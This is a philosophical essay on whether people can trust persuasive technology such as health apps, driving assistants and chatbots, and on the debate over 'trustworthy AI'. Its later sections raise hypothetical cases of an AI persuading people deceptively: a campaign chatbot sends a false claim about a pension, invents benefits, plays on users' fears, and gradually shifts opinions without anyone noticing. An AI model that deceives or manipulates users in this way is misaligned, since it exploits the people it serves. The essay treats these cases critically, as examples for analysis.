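# Trust in Persuasive Technology: Whether Users Can Trust Systems Designed to Influence Them, and What Would Make Such Systems Trustworthy

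## Persuasive technology, and how trust differs from reliance

Persuasive technology is interactive technology that people build or use to change what someone thinks or does. Much of it deals with health. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* (Jacobs, 2019) describes a fork that tracks how its owner eats and encourages slower eating, a pill bottle whose cap flashes when a dose is due, and an app that shows people who are giving up alcohol how much money they have saved. Other systems promote safe driving, recycling or a political candidate. All of them raise the question of whether the people they influence can trust them or only rely on them, which hardly comes up with a simple tool like a hammer. The terms "persuasive technology" and "trust" both need some care, because researchers define the first in conflicting ways and philosophers disagree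 about what the second is, even between two people.

### What counts as persuasive technology

The psychologist B. J. Fogg made persuasive technology a field of study in 1997, and his book *Persuasive Technology* (2003) defined it as "any interactive computing system designed to change people's attitudes or behaviors". Such systems existed before they had that name. In the late 1970s, a computer program called the Body Awareness Resource Network taught adolescents about smoking, drugs and exercise to change their habits.

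Fogg (1998) had already argued in *Persuasive Computers* that persuasion requires an intention, which is why the word "designed" matters here. A rainstorm leads people to buy umbrellas but does not persuade them, because nobody sent it for that purpose. On Fogg's account, computers have no intentions either, and one counts as persuasive only when somebody creates, distributes or adopts it in order to affect attitudes or behaviour. Fogg's examples are a company that makes video games to teach children good health habits, a mother who gives her son an electronic organiser in the hope of making him more organised, and a person who buys a calorie counter to change their own eating. The buyer of the calorie counter is both persuader and persuaded, while the children and the son are subject to somebody else's aim. That somebody may be the designer or the deployer, the person or organisation that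 puts the system to use.

Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa (2009), in *Persuasive Systems Design*, widened the range of outcomes. By their definition, a persuasive system may change an attitude or behaviour, reinforce one the user already has, or shape one where the user had none. It must do so without coercion or deception, a restriction that also appears in the definition of persuasion in Fogg's book. When Fogg asked students for examples of persuasion on the web, some brought in banner advertisements that reported false emergencies, such as a warning that the computer was running out of resources. Fogg ruled these out because they change what people do by deceiving them. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa add that persuasion should always be open, and in particular that designers should reveal the bias behind a system.

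Later writers dropped the restriction. Faraoni (2023), in *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*, quotes a definition by Kampik and colleagues, who wanted to include harmful cases. They define a persuasive technology as an information system that proactively affects human behaviour "in or against the interests of its users".

Under the narrow definitions, deceptive apps do not count as persuasive technology, so part of the question of whether users can trust it is settled by definition. That gives users little help, because a false warning and a true one can look the same on the screen. The broader definition includes any interactive system designed to change attitudes or behaviour. Whether users can trust a particular system, which is what they most need to know, then remains open.

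Nickel and Spahn, in *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology*, point out that a blinking seat-belt light in a car amounts to an instruction to put on the seat belt. The message never varies and the driver cannot answer it. A driving assistant might instead encourage its user to save fuel by displaying consumption, praising gentle acceleration and suggesting a lower speed on the motorway. The driver may well care about saving fuel, but also cares about arriving on time, and the assistant promotes only fuel saving.

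The last example is a chatbot that argues for a view, such as that the user should support a new tax. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish such systems by their ability to adjust their approach in real time as the user replies and, over a long exchange, to move someone in steps too small to notice. They also observe that chatbots may persuade people when nobody designed them to, which fits badly with Fogg's test of intention. A chatbot that a deployer has set to argue a case easily passes that test.

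### Between argument and coercion

Persuasion in the everyday sense lies somewhere between rational argument and coercion. A fitness coach who explains the proven health benefits of exercise is making a rational argument, which the client can check and disagree with. Coercion leaves the victim no real choice, as when a mugger demands a wallet under threat of violence. Manipulation deceives people or bypasses their judgment instead of giving them reasons to assess, and the banner with the false emergency is an everyday example. The seat-belt light fits none of these categories well. It offers no argument, but it reminds the driver of a reason they already understand, and the driver is free to ignore it. Calvaresi and colleagues (2025), in *Computational persuasion technologies, explainability, and ethical-legal implications*, use this freedom to distinguish persuasion from manipulation and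 coercion, because persuasion leaves people with all the alternatives they had before.

Scholars disagree about which kinds of influence count as persuasion. In the bioethics literature that Jacobs reviews, "persuasion" usually means persuasion by reasons alone, and "manipulation" covers everything between reasons and force. Jacobs finds this too narrow and lets persuasion include framing, default settings, appeals to emotion and peer pressure, if the influence meets three conditions. It must not block or significantly burden any option, the person must be aware of it and of how it works, and it must serve that person's interests and goals. El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" as an umbrella term that includes both rational persuasion and manipulation.

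The fitness coach example shows that the disagreement goes beyond labels. Suppose the coach explains the health benefits and then also shames the client about his body. El-Sayed and colleagues count the shaming as manipulative and use the case to argue that the two kinds of persuasion are hard to separate in practice. Jacobs takes a definition from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), which defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. But the client can see what the coach is doing, and the shaming may work on him anyway. Manipulation is often hidden, then, but it probably doesn't have to be.

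Awareness still matters in other cases. Faraoni discusses a cafeteria owner who puts the salad in front of the dessert because people tend to take what is within easy reach. The owner removes no options and tells no lies. On Faraoni's reading, the arrangement can still count as manipulative if it works on automatic thinking and the customer does not notice it. The same counter might therefore manipulate one customer but only encourage another who has noticed the arrangement and welcomes it. Whether a system manipulates can depend on the user as well as the design, which makes it hard to certify a persuasive system as honest once and for all.

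### Relying and trusting

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses two cases to explain Annette Baier's distinction between trust and reliance. Suppose someone walks past your office every day at five minutes to noon, and you begin to rely on this as the signal to leave for your class. If the walker doesn't come one day and you are late, you may be disappointed, but you have no complaint, since the walker owed you nothing and may not have known you existed. If a friend had instead promised to knock on your door at that time and forgotten, you would have a complaint, because you trusted your friend and your friend let you down.

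In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier illustrates reliance without trust with Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours set their day by him. If he had slept in, they would have had grounds only for disappointment, whereas people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Reliance can also continue after trust ends. Shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves may stop trusting the other people in the shop but keep buying there, relying on those people's fear of the new security guards.

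Neither trust nor reliance requires certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out Richard Holton's view that relying on something means planning around the supposition that it will happen, which a person can do while having doubts. Trust and reliance differ in the kind of expectation they involve. A predictive expectation is a belief about what will happen, such as that the walker will pass at five to twelve, while a normative expectation is the attitude that something ought to happen, however likely it is. Philip Nickel, writing about information technology in health care, defines trust as a willingness to rely on a person or thing to act in ways that benefit or protect oneself, together with the normative expectation that it should perform in a particular way.

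Baier points out that comedians, advertisers and blackmailers all depend on other people's reactions, but that this dependence does not amount to trust. A company that builds a persuasive system is in the same position as the advertiser, because its product succeeds only if users respond as the designers predict. That dependence gives the company no reason to care about users' welfare, and any trust in the relationship has to come from the users.

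For Baier, to trust someone is to expect their goodwill. The truster depends on the other person caring, at least minimally, about the truster or the thing entrusted, and accepts the risk that this care will end. Fear, habit or calculation might make the other person equally predictable, but would support only reliance.

Karen Jones once held a version of Baier's view but later replaced goodwill with responsiveness. In her later view, the truster expects the other person to treat being counted on as a reason to come through. That person may ultimately act from love, duty or conscientiousness, so long as they are not indifferent or hostile.

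Katherine Hawley distinguishes trust from reliance by commitment. Trusting a friend to knock means believing that the friend has a commitment to knock and relying on the friend to meet it, whatever the motive. Hawley imagines someone who has come to rely on a partner to cook every evening. If the partner never committed to cooking, that person has no grounds for feeling betrayed when dinner isn't made.

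Russell Hardin ties trust to self-interest. The truster expects the other person to count the truster's interests among their own because that person wants the relationship to continue. Hardin calls this "encapsulated interest", and it explains how people can trust someone while knowing little more than what that person stands to gain.

Each of these accounts has counterexamples. Onora O'Neill observed, against Baier, that patients may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any goodwill. Jones's account requires the trusted person to know that someone is counting on them, but Baier thinks people often trust others who don't know this. Andrew Kirton challenges Hawley's account with the case of a sailor in the water after his ship sank. The sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore their commitment to save the officers first, since the officers were safer in lifeboats. The rescuers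 kept to their commitment, and the sailor felt betrayed.

The objection to Hardin applies most directly to commercial technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. This leads him to look after most of their interests, but not their interest in being more than objects to him. They do not know he sees them this way, so he can neglect that interest without losing them. He is reliable, but few would call him trustworthy. A company that wants to keep its users is in a similar position. It has a reason to serve the interests whose neglect would drive users away, and much less reason to serve interests they do not know are at stake.

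### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing it is directed at. On Nickel's account, a system is trustworthy if it is likely to perform as expected and meets the normative expectations of those who trust it. Often one is present without the other, as when investors trust a plausible swindler or an honest newcomer waits years to be trusted. A person can even have excellent reasons to trust someone who turns out to be untrustworthy. A lack of trust is also different from distrust. Most drivers, for example, have probably never formed either attitude towards the seat-belt light.

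Designers can increase users' trust in a system without making the system more trustworthy. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa list 28 design principles for persuasive systems in four groups, one of which covers ways to support the system's credibility. Supporting credibility is not wrong in itself, since an honest system that nobody believes will help nobody. But the same features can make a bad system more credible too. Surveys can measure how much users trust a system, but showing that it deserves their trust requires other evidence, and for persuasive systems it is not obvious what that evidence would be.

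### When the system works on the aim

The evidence for relying on an ordinary tool is fairly simple. If an alarm clock has rung at seven every morning for a year, its owner has good reason to depend on it tomorrow. Waking at seven was the owner's aim from the start, and the record shows whether the clock has served it.

A persuasive system is designed to influence its user's aims. Suppose drivers who use a fuel-saving assistant burn less fuel. This shows that the assistant changes how people drive, but not that the drivers had reason to want the change, or that the assistant accounted for the appointments they were late for. A manipulative assistant might save as much fuel, or more. Nickel and Spahn conclude that a persuasive system is trustworthy only if it matches its user's values and functions reliably.

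Jacobs describes a case in which the system's success is the source of the harm. Elisa, an imagined woman in her early twenties, has exercise bulimia, a disorder that drives people to burn off calories through excessive exercise. She uses MyFitnessPal, a calorie-counting app that rewards users for meeting goals and lets them compare results with others. These are ordinary motivational features, but for someone with an eating disorder they can encourage longer and more frequent fasting. If Elisa eats less each week, the app will record progress. Jacobs cites research in which people with eating disorders perceived the app as contributing to their symptoms. Such reports do not prove that the app was the cause.

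In Baier's analysis of trust, one person entrusts another with a particular thing and leaves them some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has betrayed that trust, however kindly she meant it, because she took charge of more than the parents gave her. A driver who switches on the assistant may likewise mean to hand over only the job of watching the fuel gauge. If the assistant gradually teaches the driver to care less about punctuality, it has gone beyond that job, even though every figure on its display is correct.

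The extent of the problem varies. The seat-belt light mostly reminds drivers to do something they want to do anyway, and a person who installs an app to stop drinking has already chosen the aim. The chatbot's user may have had no opinion about the tax before the conversation.

Asking users afterwards whether they are happy with the result does not fully settle the matter. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa mention a person who starts using a pedometer out of curiosity about their step count and later becomes more interested in burning calories. They offer this as a reason for systems to adapt to their users' changing goals, and often it is. But the pedometer may have helped to change the goal. In that case the user's satisfaction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the user is judging the device by a standard it helped to set.

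## The view that only people and organisations can be trusted

Most philosophers who write about trust hold some version of the view that people, and perhaps organisations, can deserve trust, while machines can only be reliable or unreliable. On this view, a device that influences its user's aims is not itself something to trust. Drivers can rely on a fuel-saving assistant to report consumption correctly, but to find out whether it was designed to respect their other concerns, they have to ask about the company that made it.

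### The argument from motives

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the central argument for this view, although they reject it themselves. Their version is about AI systems, but it works just as well for a pill bottle:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives towards the person who trusts it, or keeps moral obligations to that person.
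2. Artefacts have no motives and no moral obligations.
3. Therefore, artefacts cannot be trustworthy.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

The main argument that trustworthiness requires motives is based on how people react when things go wrong. Richard Holton holds that machines can only disappoint people, not betray them. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, quotes an example from Katherine Hawley. If a friend agrees to look after a precious vase and carelessly breaks it, the owner may be angry and want an apology. If a shelf collapses under the vase, the owner may be just as upset, but demanding an apology from the shelf would make no sense.

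Holton explains the difference by what he calls the participant stance. Trusting someone partly means treating them as a person who acts freely and can deserve praise or blame. Karen Jones applied the same thought to machines in 1996, writing, "One can only trust things that have wills" (quoted in Nickel 2011, *Trust in Technological Systems*). She could rely on her old car to get her from one place to another, but she did not think it could be trustworthy.

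People do get angry at machines, so Holton's contrast is more plausible as a claim about which reactions are justified than about which ones occur. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) discusses a case in which the philosopher H. T. Tavani imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital urgently, but the robot refuses to drive through a red light and resists his attempts to take over. Tavani says he felt let down, but he thinks it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal because its programming left it no alternative.

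Few people would dispute that a pill bottle has no motives, but the case of AI systems is less clear because some show what look like signs of concern. Ryan replies that programmers can make a system imitate an emotional reaction, but its decisions still don't matter to it. His claim covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and current chatbots fit that description less well. Zanotti and colleagues accept that current systems lack motives, and treat a future machine with consciousness and free will as conjecture. If somebody did build one, a defender of the argument could accept it as trustworthy, because the argument rules out things that lack motives, whatever they are made of.

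### Trust as prediction

If trust is simply a prediction, it needs no motives. Ryan calls this the rational account of trust and agrees that AI can meet it, since people can be confident in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But Ryan argues that this account describes reliance, not trust, and uses Onora O'Neill's work to explain the difference. Competent people who look at the same record should reach similar judgments about reliability, but they may still differ about whether to trust. The parties to a peace treaty sometimes have to trust an enemy who has broken earlier promises. This is a good reason to think that trust between people involves more than prediction, but it doesn't prove that the word "trust" must always refer to motives.

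In a paper in Taddeo's *Trust in technology* (2010), a special issue of *Knowledge, Technology & Policy*, Philip Nickel, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes ask whether the notion of trustworthy technology makes sense. They divide accounts of trust into two groups. Rational-choice accounts treat trust as a calculated bet on how someone or something will perform. Nickel, Franssen and Kroes find no difference in principle between such a bet and a judgment of reliability, which engineers define as the probability that an item will work without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. On these accounts, a machine can be trustworthy only in the sense that it is reliable. Motivation-attributing accounts, such as Baier's, distinguish trust from reliability by requiring the trusted party to have particular motives.

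The three philosophers then consider the technologies that seem best suited to be objects of trust. Some are intelligent systems that interact with users. Others are complex socio-technical systems, such as banks. *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* describes these systems as made up of technologies, human agents and institutions. Both kinds are the most likely to meet a standard based on motives, because intelligent systems respond to their users and banks include people, who have motives.

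Nickel, Franssen and Kroes conclude that the motive-based notion does not apply straightforwardly to either kind of system. They think any notion that did apply would have to differ significantly from trust between people. This is plausible in the case of the bank, because its staff may care about a customer, but it is hard to see how the combination of staff, software and rules could care about anyone. Their conclusion is weaker than Jones's, because it leaves room for another notion of trust that fits technology. Nickel proposed one soon afterwards, arguing that trust in an artefact is more than trust in its makers.

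The bank also creates a problem for the view that only people and organisations deserve trust. If trust depends on somebody feeling goodwill, organisations seem to fail the test along with machines. Ryan notes that some philosophers think an organisation can itself have commitments to people, while others take trust in an organisation to be trust in its members. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* instead draws the line at what can respond to being trusted, and argues that institutions and even animals could do so but narrow AI cannot. For companies, Hawley's account of trust in terms of commitment seems the most useful, because a company can make a commitment and customers or a court can hold the company to it.

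### The dispute over "trustworthy AI"

The argument became a public dispute in 2019, when an expert group set up by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group wanted the technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the group's 52 members, called this "conceptual nonsense" in a commentary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He wrote that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He considered the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, but thought the talk of trustworthy AI was really about developing future markets.

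Ryan defended the objection at greater length a year later and proposed speaking of "reliable AI" instead. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) reviews several other critics. Joanna Bryson argues that trust exists only between peers, and that software is not a peer of the people who use it. Margit Sutrop holds that trust involves two-way communication, in which the trusted party expresses competence, goodwill and commitment. A chatbot can easily generate the words "I promise to act in your interest", so Sutrop would need to explain why this doesn't count as expressing a commitment. The obvious answer is that nobody can hold the chatbot to it. Freiman expects people to keep using the term "trustworthy AI" whatever philosophers recommend, partly because governments have already based legislation on it.

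Zanotti and colleagues point out that if machines are the wrong kind of thing to be trustworthy, they are also the wrong kind of thing to be untrustworthy. Someone who warned a friend that a diet app is untrustworthy would then be mistaken, unless they meant its maker. Zanotti and colleagues would rather keep the notion of trustworthy AI, separate it from trust between people, and apply it to the ethical aspects of design and use that reliability leaves out. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) add in *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI* that the "nonsense" objection rests on two assumptions, one about how trustworthy AI relates to trust between people and one about whether the word "trust" applies to AI literally. They argue that giving up either assumption is enough to answer the objection.

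Giacomo Zanotti has also argued that AI design should not aim for actual trust, in a paper whose abstract appears in OwnYourAI's *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted*. He reasons that people's trust depends on many contextual and non-rational factors that may have little to do with whether a system deserves it. Zanotti and Metzinger disagree over the word "trustworthy", but both are suspicious of efforts to make people trust AI.

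Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "trustworthy". If people agreed to use the word differently for machines, the charge of nonsense would no longer apply. But Metzinger also argued that good, robust AI makes an unethical company or government more effective at behaving unethically, and that argument does not depend on the word. It matters for persuasive technology because a system that reliably changes people's behaviour does more harm when misused than one that often fails.

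Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, argue that we should speak of relying on voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri rather than trusting them. They think that trust requires the truster to accept vulnerability and the trusted party to accept a commitment, and that AI systems cannot be under an obligation to act in anyone's best interests. They also find it absurd to call a person vulnerable to an AI, because this would imply that the machine might betray them. Ryan seems more convincing on this point. Ryan accepts that people are physically, emotionally and financially vulnerable to AI, and denies only that AI can betray them.

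Stamatiou and Karakonstantis are more persuasive when they explain why people talk about trusting these devices anyway. A voice assistant does so many things through one simple interface that users find it hard to say what they are relying on it to do. Its makers also design it to seem sociable, and it usually doesn't indicate how certain its statements are. In one of their examples, Google Maps led an American couple into a dangerous neighbourhood, where attackers robbed and seriously injured them. Navigation apps do not claim to protect drivers from crime, but users may still come to expect it. The couple held Google responsible and sued the company.

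### The device as a letter

The philosopher Joseph Pitt summed up this view as "technology is humanity at work" in *It's not about technology*, another paper in the 2010 special issue. According to Freiman, Pitt holds that talk of trusting a technology is really about the people behind it. Gloria Origgi gives the example of a person crossing a bridge, who trusts its builders and those responsible for maintaining it. Cook (2010), replying to Pitt, disagreed about what trust is but accepted his conclusion.

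Persuasive systems may be the best example for Pitt's case. A bridge holds people up whatever its builders wanted from them, but on Fogg's account a system counts as persuasive only because somebody intended it to persuade. It resembles a letter in this way. Someone who receives a letter urging them to support a new tax asks who wrote it, what the writer stands to gain and whether the writer is hiding anything, rather than whether the paper is honest.

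The comparison also helps with the cases that make persuasive systems hard to assess. In Jacobs's example of Elisa, a young woman with exercise bulimia, the developers of the calorie-counting app chose to reward users for meeting goals. They can find out how those rewards affect people with eating disorders, and they can change the rewards. The app itself has no opinion about whether Elisa should eat less. A driver who is annoyed that the fuel-saving assistant ignores punctuality can likewise ask the manufacturer why, and the manufacturer can explain the choice or apologise for it. In Nickel's *Trust in engineering*, engineers "stand behind" the artefacts that other people rely on directly. Interview participants in *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* similarly wanted identifiable people to be accountable for the robots.

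A letter usually has one writer, but a persuasive system may have several people or organisations behind it. Suppose a hospital gives its patients an exercise app that a software firm designed and an insurer pays for. The patients may have good reasons to trust the hospital but know nothing about the insurer, which may mainly want to cut costs. The advice to trust the writer and not the letter is of little use to them unless they know who is behind the app and which of them decided what it promotes.

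### Who answers for the machine

Some defenders of this view think that calling machines trustworthy does practical harm. Ryan argues that it diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use AI, since the trusted party is normally the one who answers for a failure. A machine cannot do this, so if people blame the machine, nobody may be held responsible. Freiman sees a risk to the social arrangements that make people accountable and liable for what they do. *AI vs “AI”*, an essay from Technology and Society, accuses some companies of marketing their AI as trustworthy while also describing it as beyond its creators' control after release.

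The worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction about how language affects blame, and Ryan supports it with argument rather than measurements. The European guidelines that provoked the dispute are a partial counterexample, since they use the word "trustworthy" throughout but, as Ryan acknowledges, also call for mechanisms to ensure responsibility and accountability for AI systems. The word "reliable" would not prevent evasion either, because a company could call its product reliable and still blame a bad result on the software. Users are protected when it is clear who has to put things right, and a change of vocabulary alone does not make that clear.

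### Messages that nobody wrote

The comparison with a letter works less well for systems that learn. When a campaign uses a chatbot to argue for a new tax, nobody writes its sentences. Suppose it sends a retired user the false message that the tax will raise her pension. If someone had written that in a letter, they would have lied or made a mistake. But the campaign's staff may never have thought about pensions, and might have been horrified to read the message.

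Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that nobody has enough control over what a learning machine does for traditional ways of assigning responsibility to fit, and that it would be unfair to hold its designers responsible. Ryan replies that those who develop and use AI remain responsible even when it behaves in ways they did not intend. Companies that sell other products already have a duty to ensure that these don't harm people. It would be absurd for a car manufacturer to disclaim responsibility for a crash because the fault lay in the car's own decision-making. Ryan answers the objection that this would slow progress by saying that companies should bear responsibility if it makes them more cautious and their products safer.

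Bryson adds that institutions are also complex and autonomous, yet people still hold them to account, often because somebody keeps records of who did what and why. Deploying a chatbot is more like sending out campaign volunteers without a script than like sending a letter. The campaign chooses whom to send and what to tell them, though not the words they use, and it can call them back when complaints arrive. The chatbot's deployer decides what to instruct it to do, how thoroughly to test it and whether to keep using it. The comparison is imperfect because a volunteer can be personally trusted or blamed, while on the motive-based view a chatbot cannot.

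This reply seems right about responsibility, but it doesn't settle whether the retired user should believe the message about her pension. Knowing that the writer of an ordinary letter is honest and well informed is a good reason to believe the letter. Knowing the same about a campaign is a weaker reason to believe its chatbot. An honest campaign may still have a system that invents benefits or plays on the fears of anxious users, because it learned that such messages work. To rule this out, the user needs evidence about how the chatbot behaves. Defenders of the view can accept this, but they would call it evidence for relying on the chatbot, and would say that the user trusts the campaign to have gathered it.

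A system may also persuade people without anyone intending it to, as El-Sayed and colleagues mention. If a homework assistant gradually changes a student's opinion about the tax, its maker is still responsible for offering it to students and for investigating its effects on them. But the student cannot judge this influence by asking what the maker wanted, because the maker had no view about the tax to promote.

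## The view that technology can be trusted without having a mind

A student whose homework assistant is gradually changing their opinions needs to know about the assistant itself, whatever its maker intended. Some philosophers think the student can sensibly ask whether to trust it. They agree that the assistant has no goodwill toward anyone and makes no commitments, but deny that all trust requires them. Nickel argues that people trust a device when they willingly rely on it and feel entitled to expect it to work properly. Nguyen says they trust it when they stop questioning whether it will work. Both begin with ordinary things such as cars and ropes, and their accounts fit some persuasive systems better than others.

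### Why trust in a car is not only trust in its maker

Gloria Origgi's remark that a person crossing a bridge trusts its builders seems to apply to cars too. Nickel tests the idea on his Honda. If trusting the car meant trusting the Honda Motor Company, he would be trusting the company's employees to fire the ignition when he turns the key. But the employees only built the car, and the driver depends on the car itself to fire the ignition.

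Nickel's principle is that people can trust something to perform in a certain way only if they, or someone they care about, could realistically rely on it to do so. Drivers don't rely on Honda's employees to fire the ignition, so they don't trust the employees to do it. If they trust anything to do it, they trust the car.

The principle is conditional, so Karen Jones, who thought that her old car could be reliable but never trustworthy, could accept it and reply that drivers trust Honda to build good cars but only rely on the car to start. The example shows that the two attitudes have different objects, but Nickel needs a separate argument to show that the attitude towards the car is trust.

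Nguyen gives other reasons for separating trust in an object from trust in its maker. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope needs to know what has happened to it over the years, not just that the manufacturer had good intentions. Nguyen adds that the creators of many machine-learning systems no longer fully understand or control them.

The principle also applies to the retired user who received a false message about her pension from the campaign chatbot. Nobody at the campaign wrote the message, so she doesn't rely on the staff for its accuracy. If she trusts anything to get the facts right, she trusts the chatbot.

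### Entitlement to a performance

Nickel sets two conditions for trust in a technology. The user must think the technology is likely enough to perform, compared with the alternatives, to be worth staking something of value on. The user must also feel entitled to that performance. People usually express this sense of entitlement by saying what the technology is "supposed to" do. For example, a word processor is supposed to save a document when the writer clicks "save".

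Coins show the difference between the two conditions. Someone who bets on heads and loses has no complaint against the coin, because coins aren't supposed to land heads. If a vending machine rejects a good coin, the coin owner's irritation makes more sense, because the coin is supposed to work as money. The owner staked something on the coin both times, but felt entitled to its performance only at the vending machine.

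This entitlement has something in common with a prediction. Drivers can't inspect every part of a car before every trip, so they rely on it without proof, and Nickel thinks that in a technological age people can doubt one device only while relying confidently on many others. But a prediction cannot explain why a driver gets angry when the car doesn't start. The failure doesn't even contradict a judgment that the car would very probably start, and Nickel would expect someone who had only made a prediction to feel puzzled or curious.

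The philosopher Maarten Franssen has analysed a driver's entitlement to have the car start partly as a claim right against the manufacturer or dealer. Such a right can explain the driver's anger when the car doesn't start. But a claim right requires somebody with a duty, as when the loser of a bet owes the winner three apples, and Nickel replies that people feel entitled to many things that nobody owes them. For example, a baker who prepares dough in the evening counts on her own memory to finish the job the next day. She may be angry with herself if she forgets, but she has no right against anyone.

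Another of Nickel's examples is less convincing than the one about the baker. In Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and by convention the original caller rang back. Nickel thinks nobody had a duty to ring back, but a caller who left a friend waiting by the phone seems to have let the friend down a little.

For Nickel, the entitlement comes first from a thing's function, which includes what people created it to do and probably also what they advertised and sold it to do. When it fails, the user may also claim compensation or blame the designer, but those claims need their own support. Nickel doesn't try to show that the feeling of entitlement is ultimately legitimate. Similarly, philosophers who reject free will may think that blame is never justified but still accept that people blame each other.

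On this account, trust requires willing reliance, which is hard to identify when people have no choice. Nickel discusses a 2007 paper by Fadi Salem on electronic voting in the United Arab Emirates, where the rulers' courts appointed the few thousand citizens who could vote. Salem suggested that the clearest sign of voters' trust might be that nobody had asked for a recount or recorded any fraud. Nickel points out that people may put up with a system grudgingly, so he would rather ask whether they would choose it, and feel entitled to its performance, if they had a real alternative. The same question applies to a fitness app that an employer makes compulsory, since staff may use it often only because they have to.

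### Whose purpose the system performs

If the campaign's chatbot talks a user into supporting the new tax, it has done what it was built to do. If it had failed, the campaign's staff would have been the ones with reason to be frustrated, because they wanted a system that persuades. The user never wanted it to persuade him, and it would be odd to say that he was entitled to that. We can therefore use the entitlement account to judge whether a persuasive system performs its function, but not whether it serves the person using it.

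The purposes often overlap. A driver who buys a fuel-saving assistant and the firm that sells it both expect it to reduce consumption, and both have grounds for complaint if it doesn't. But overlap doesn't guarantee safety. In Jacobs's example, Elisa's calorie-counting app does everything its function entitles her to expect, yet may still make her eating disorder worse.

The account is more helpful when a product's advertised purpose differs from its actual one. A company might advertise a meditation app as a way to feel calmer but adjust it mainly to keep people subscribed. A subscriber who feels no calmer can point to the advertisement and say that the app isn't doing what it is supposed to do, without knowing anyone's motives. This complaint requires a definite claim, and a promise of "a better you" is too vague to support it. Nickel wants designers to make clear what a technology is and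 is not designed to do, as part of a wider case for giving users evidence.

Nickel doesn't seem to think entitlement to a performance is enough for persuasive systems. In their joint paper, Nickel and Spahn write that such systems require a more richly normative trust from users than other technologies do.

### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen's first example is the ground. People walking on pavement usually think about other things, whereas on a muddy field full of gopher holes they look carefully before each step. They rely on the ground in both places, since they have nowhere else to put their feet, but they trust only the pavement.

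Nguyen defines trusting something to do a job as having an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. A person with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that the thing will work, and to deflect questions about whether to accept this. Nguyen models the attitude on Richard Holton's account of resolutions. Someone who resolves to go running tomorrow intends to run and also intends not to reconsider when the alarm goes off. Nobody has the time or energy to keep checking everything they depend on, and trust saves mental effort in much the same way as a resolution does.

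People can have an unquestioning attitude toward something they trust and still ask many questions about it. A researcher who spends her career studying how memory fails still trusts her own memory if she recalls the time of a doctor's appointment and acts on it without questioning it. Trust can also survive an occasional doubt about a particular case, and people can investigate something thoroughly before they begin to trust it. Trust is usually limited to certain tasks, so a patient can trust a doctor's medical advice without trusting the doctor to play jazz.

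People can have good evidence that something is reliable and still not trust it. Many beginning climbers know that modern ropes don't break in normal use but still worry about the rope when they are halfway up a wall. Arno Ilgner, who trains climbers, has them climb slightly above their last anchor point and jump off repeatedly until they are bored. Then they climb a little higher and do it again. Eventually they stop thinking about the rope and can concentrate on the climb.

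Nguyen lost this kind of trust when another driver swerved across a country highway and hit his car head-on. Afterwards he thought no worse of the average driver and relied on other drivers as much as before, but he could no longer put them out of his mind.

His online calendar is a more everyday example. He goes to a meeting when it displays an alert and assumes he is free when it displays nothing.

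### Betrayal by one's own parts

Baier thought that the possibility of betrayal distinguishes trust from reliance, and Nguyen accepts this test. He therefore has to explain how a rope or a calendar could betray anyone. He starts with parts of ourselves, such as memory or shaking hands, which people say have betrayed them, although a memory has no goodwill and can't respond to someone's trust. Its failure is so upsetting because it was part of how they thought and acted. Nguyen describes the reaction as a kind of alienation, in which something that seemed to be part of us stops working with the rest of us.

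Nguyen thinks that people extend this relationship to outside things when they stop questioning them. A phone or a car then becomes part of its owner's agency, meaning the owner's ability to think, decide and act. Nguyen calls this outlook the integrative stance, in contrast to the participant stance that Holton thinks we take towards people. The integrative stance involves a normative expectation about how the parts of a whole ought to function together, but this expectation doesn't rest on a moral commitment.

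This would explain why some broken objects upset people more than others. If Nguyen's bookshelf collapses, he is deeply annoyed. If his computer mouse starts moving the pointer erratically, he reacts more sharply, because the mouse had become part of how he acts. Farmers depend on the weather far more than most people depend on a mouse, but Nguyen has seen little talk of the weather betraying them. He suggests this is because farmers never tried to make the weather part of themselves.

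Nguyen offers the unquestioning attitude as a second form of trust, alongside the kind that involves goodwill or commitment. He doesn't claim that a rope deserves moral criticism, and he can accept much of what Holton and Jones say about trust between people, so his disagreement with them is narrower than it first appears.

### Whether frustration shows trust or only habit

Much of the support for both accounts comes from how people react when things break, but habit might explain those reactions more simply. People get used to things working, and an interrupted habit is unpleasant. Someone who expects one more stair in the dark gets a nasty jolt when there isn't one, but it would be strange to say that the missing stair had let them down.

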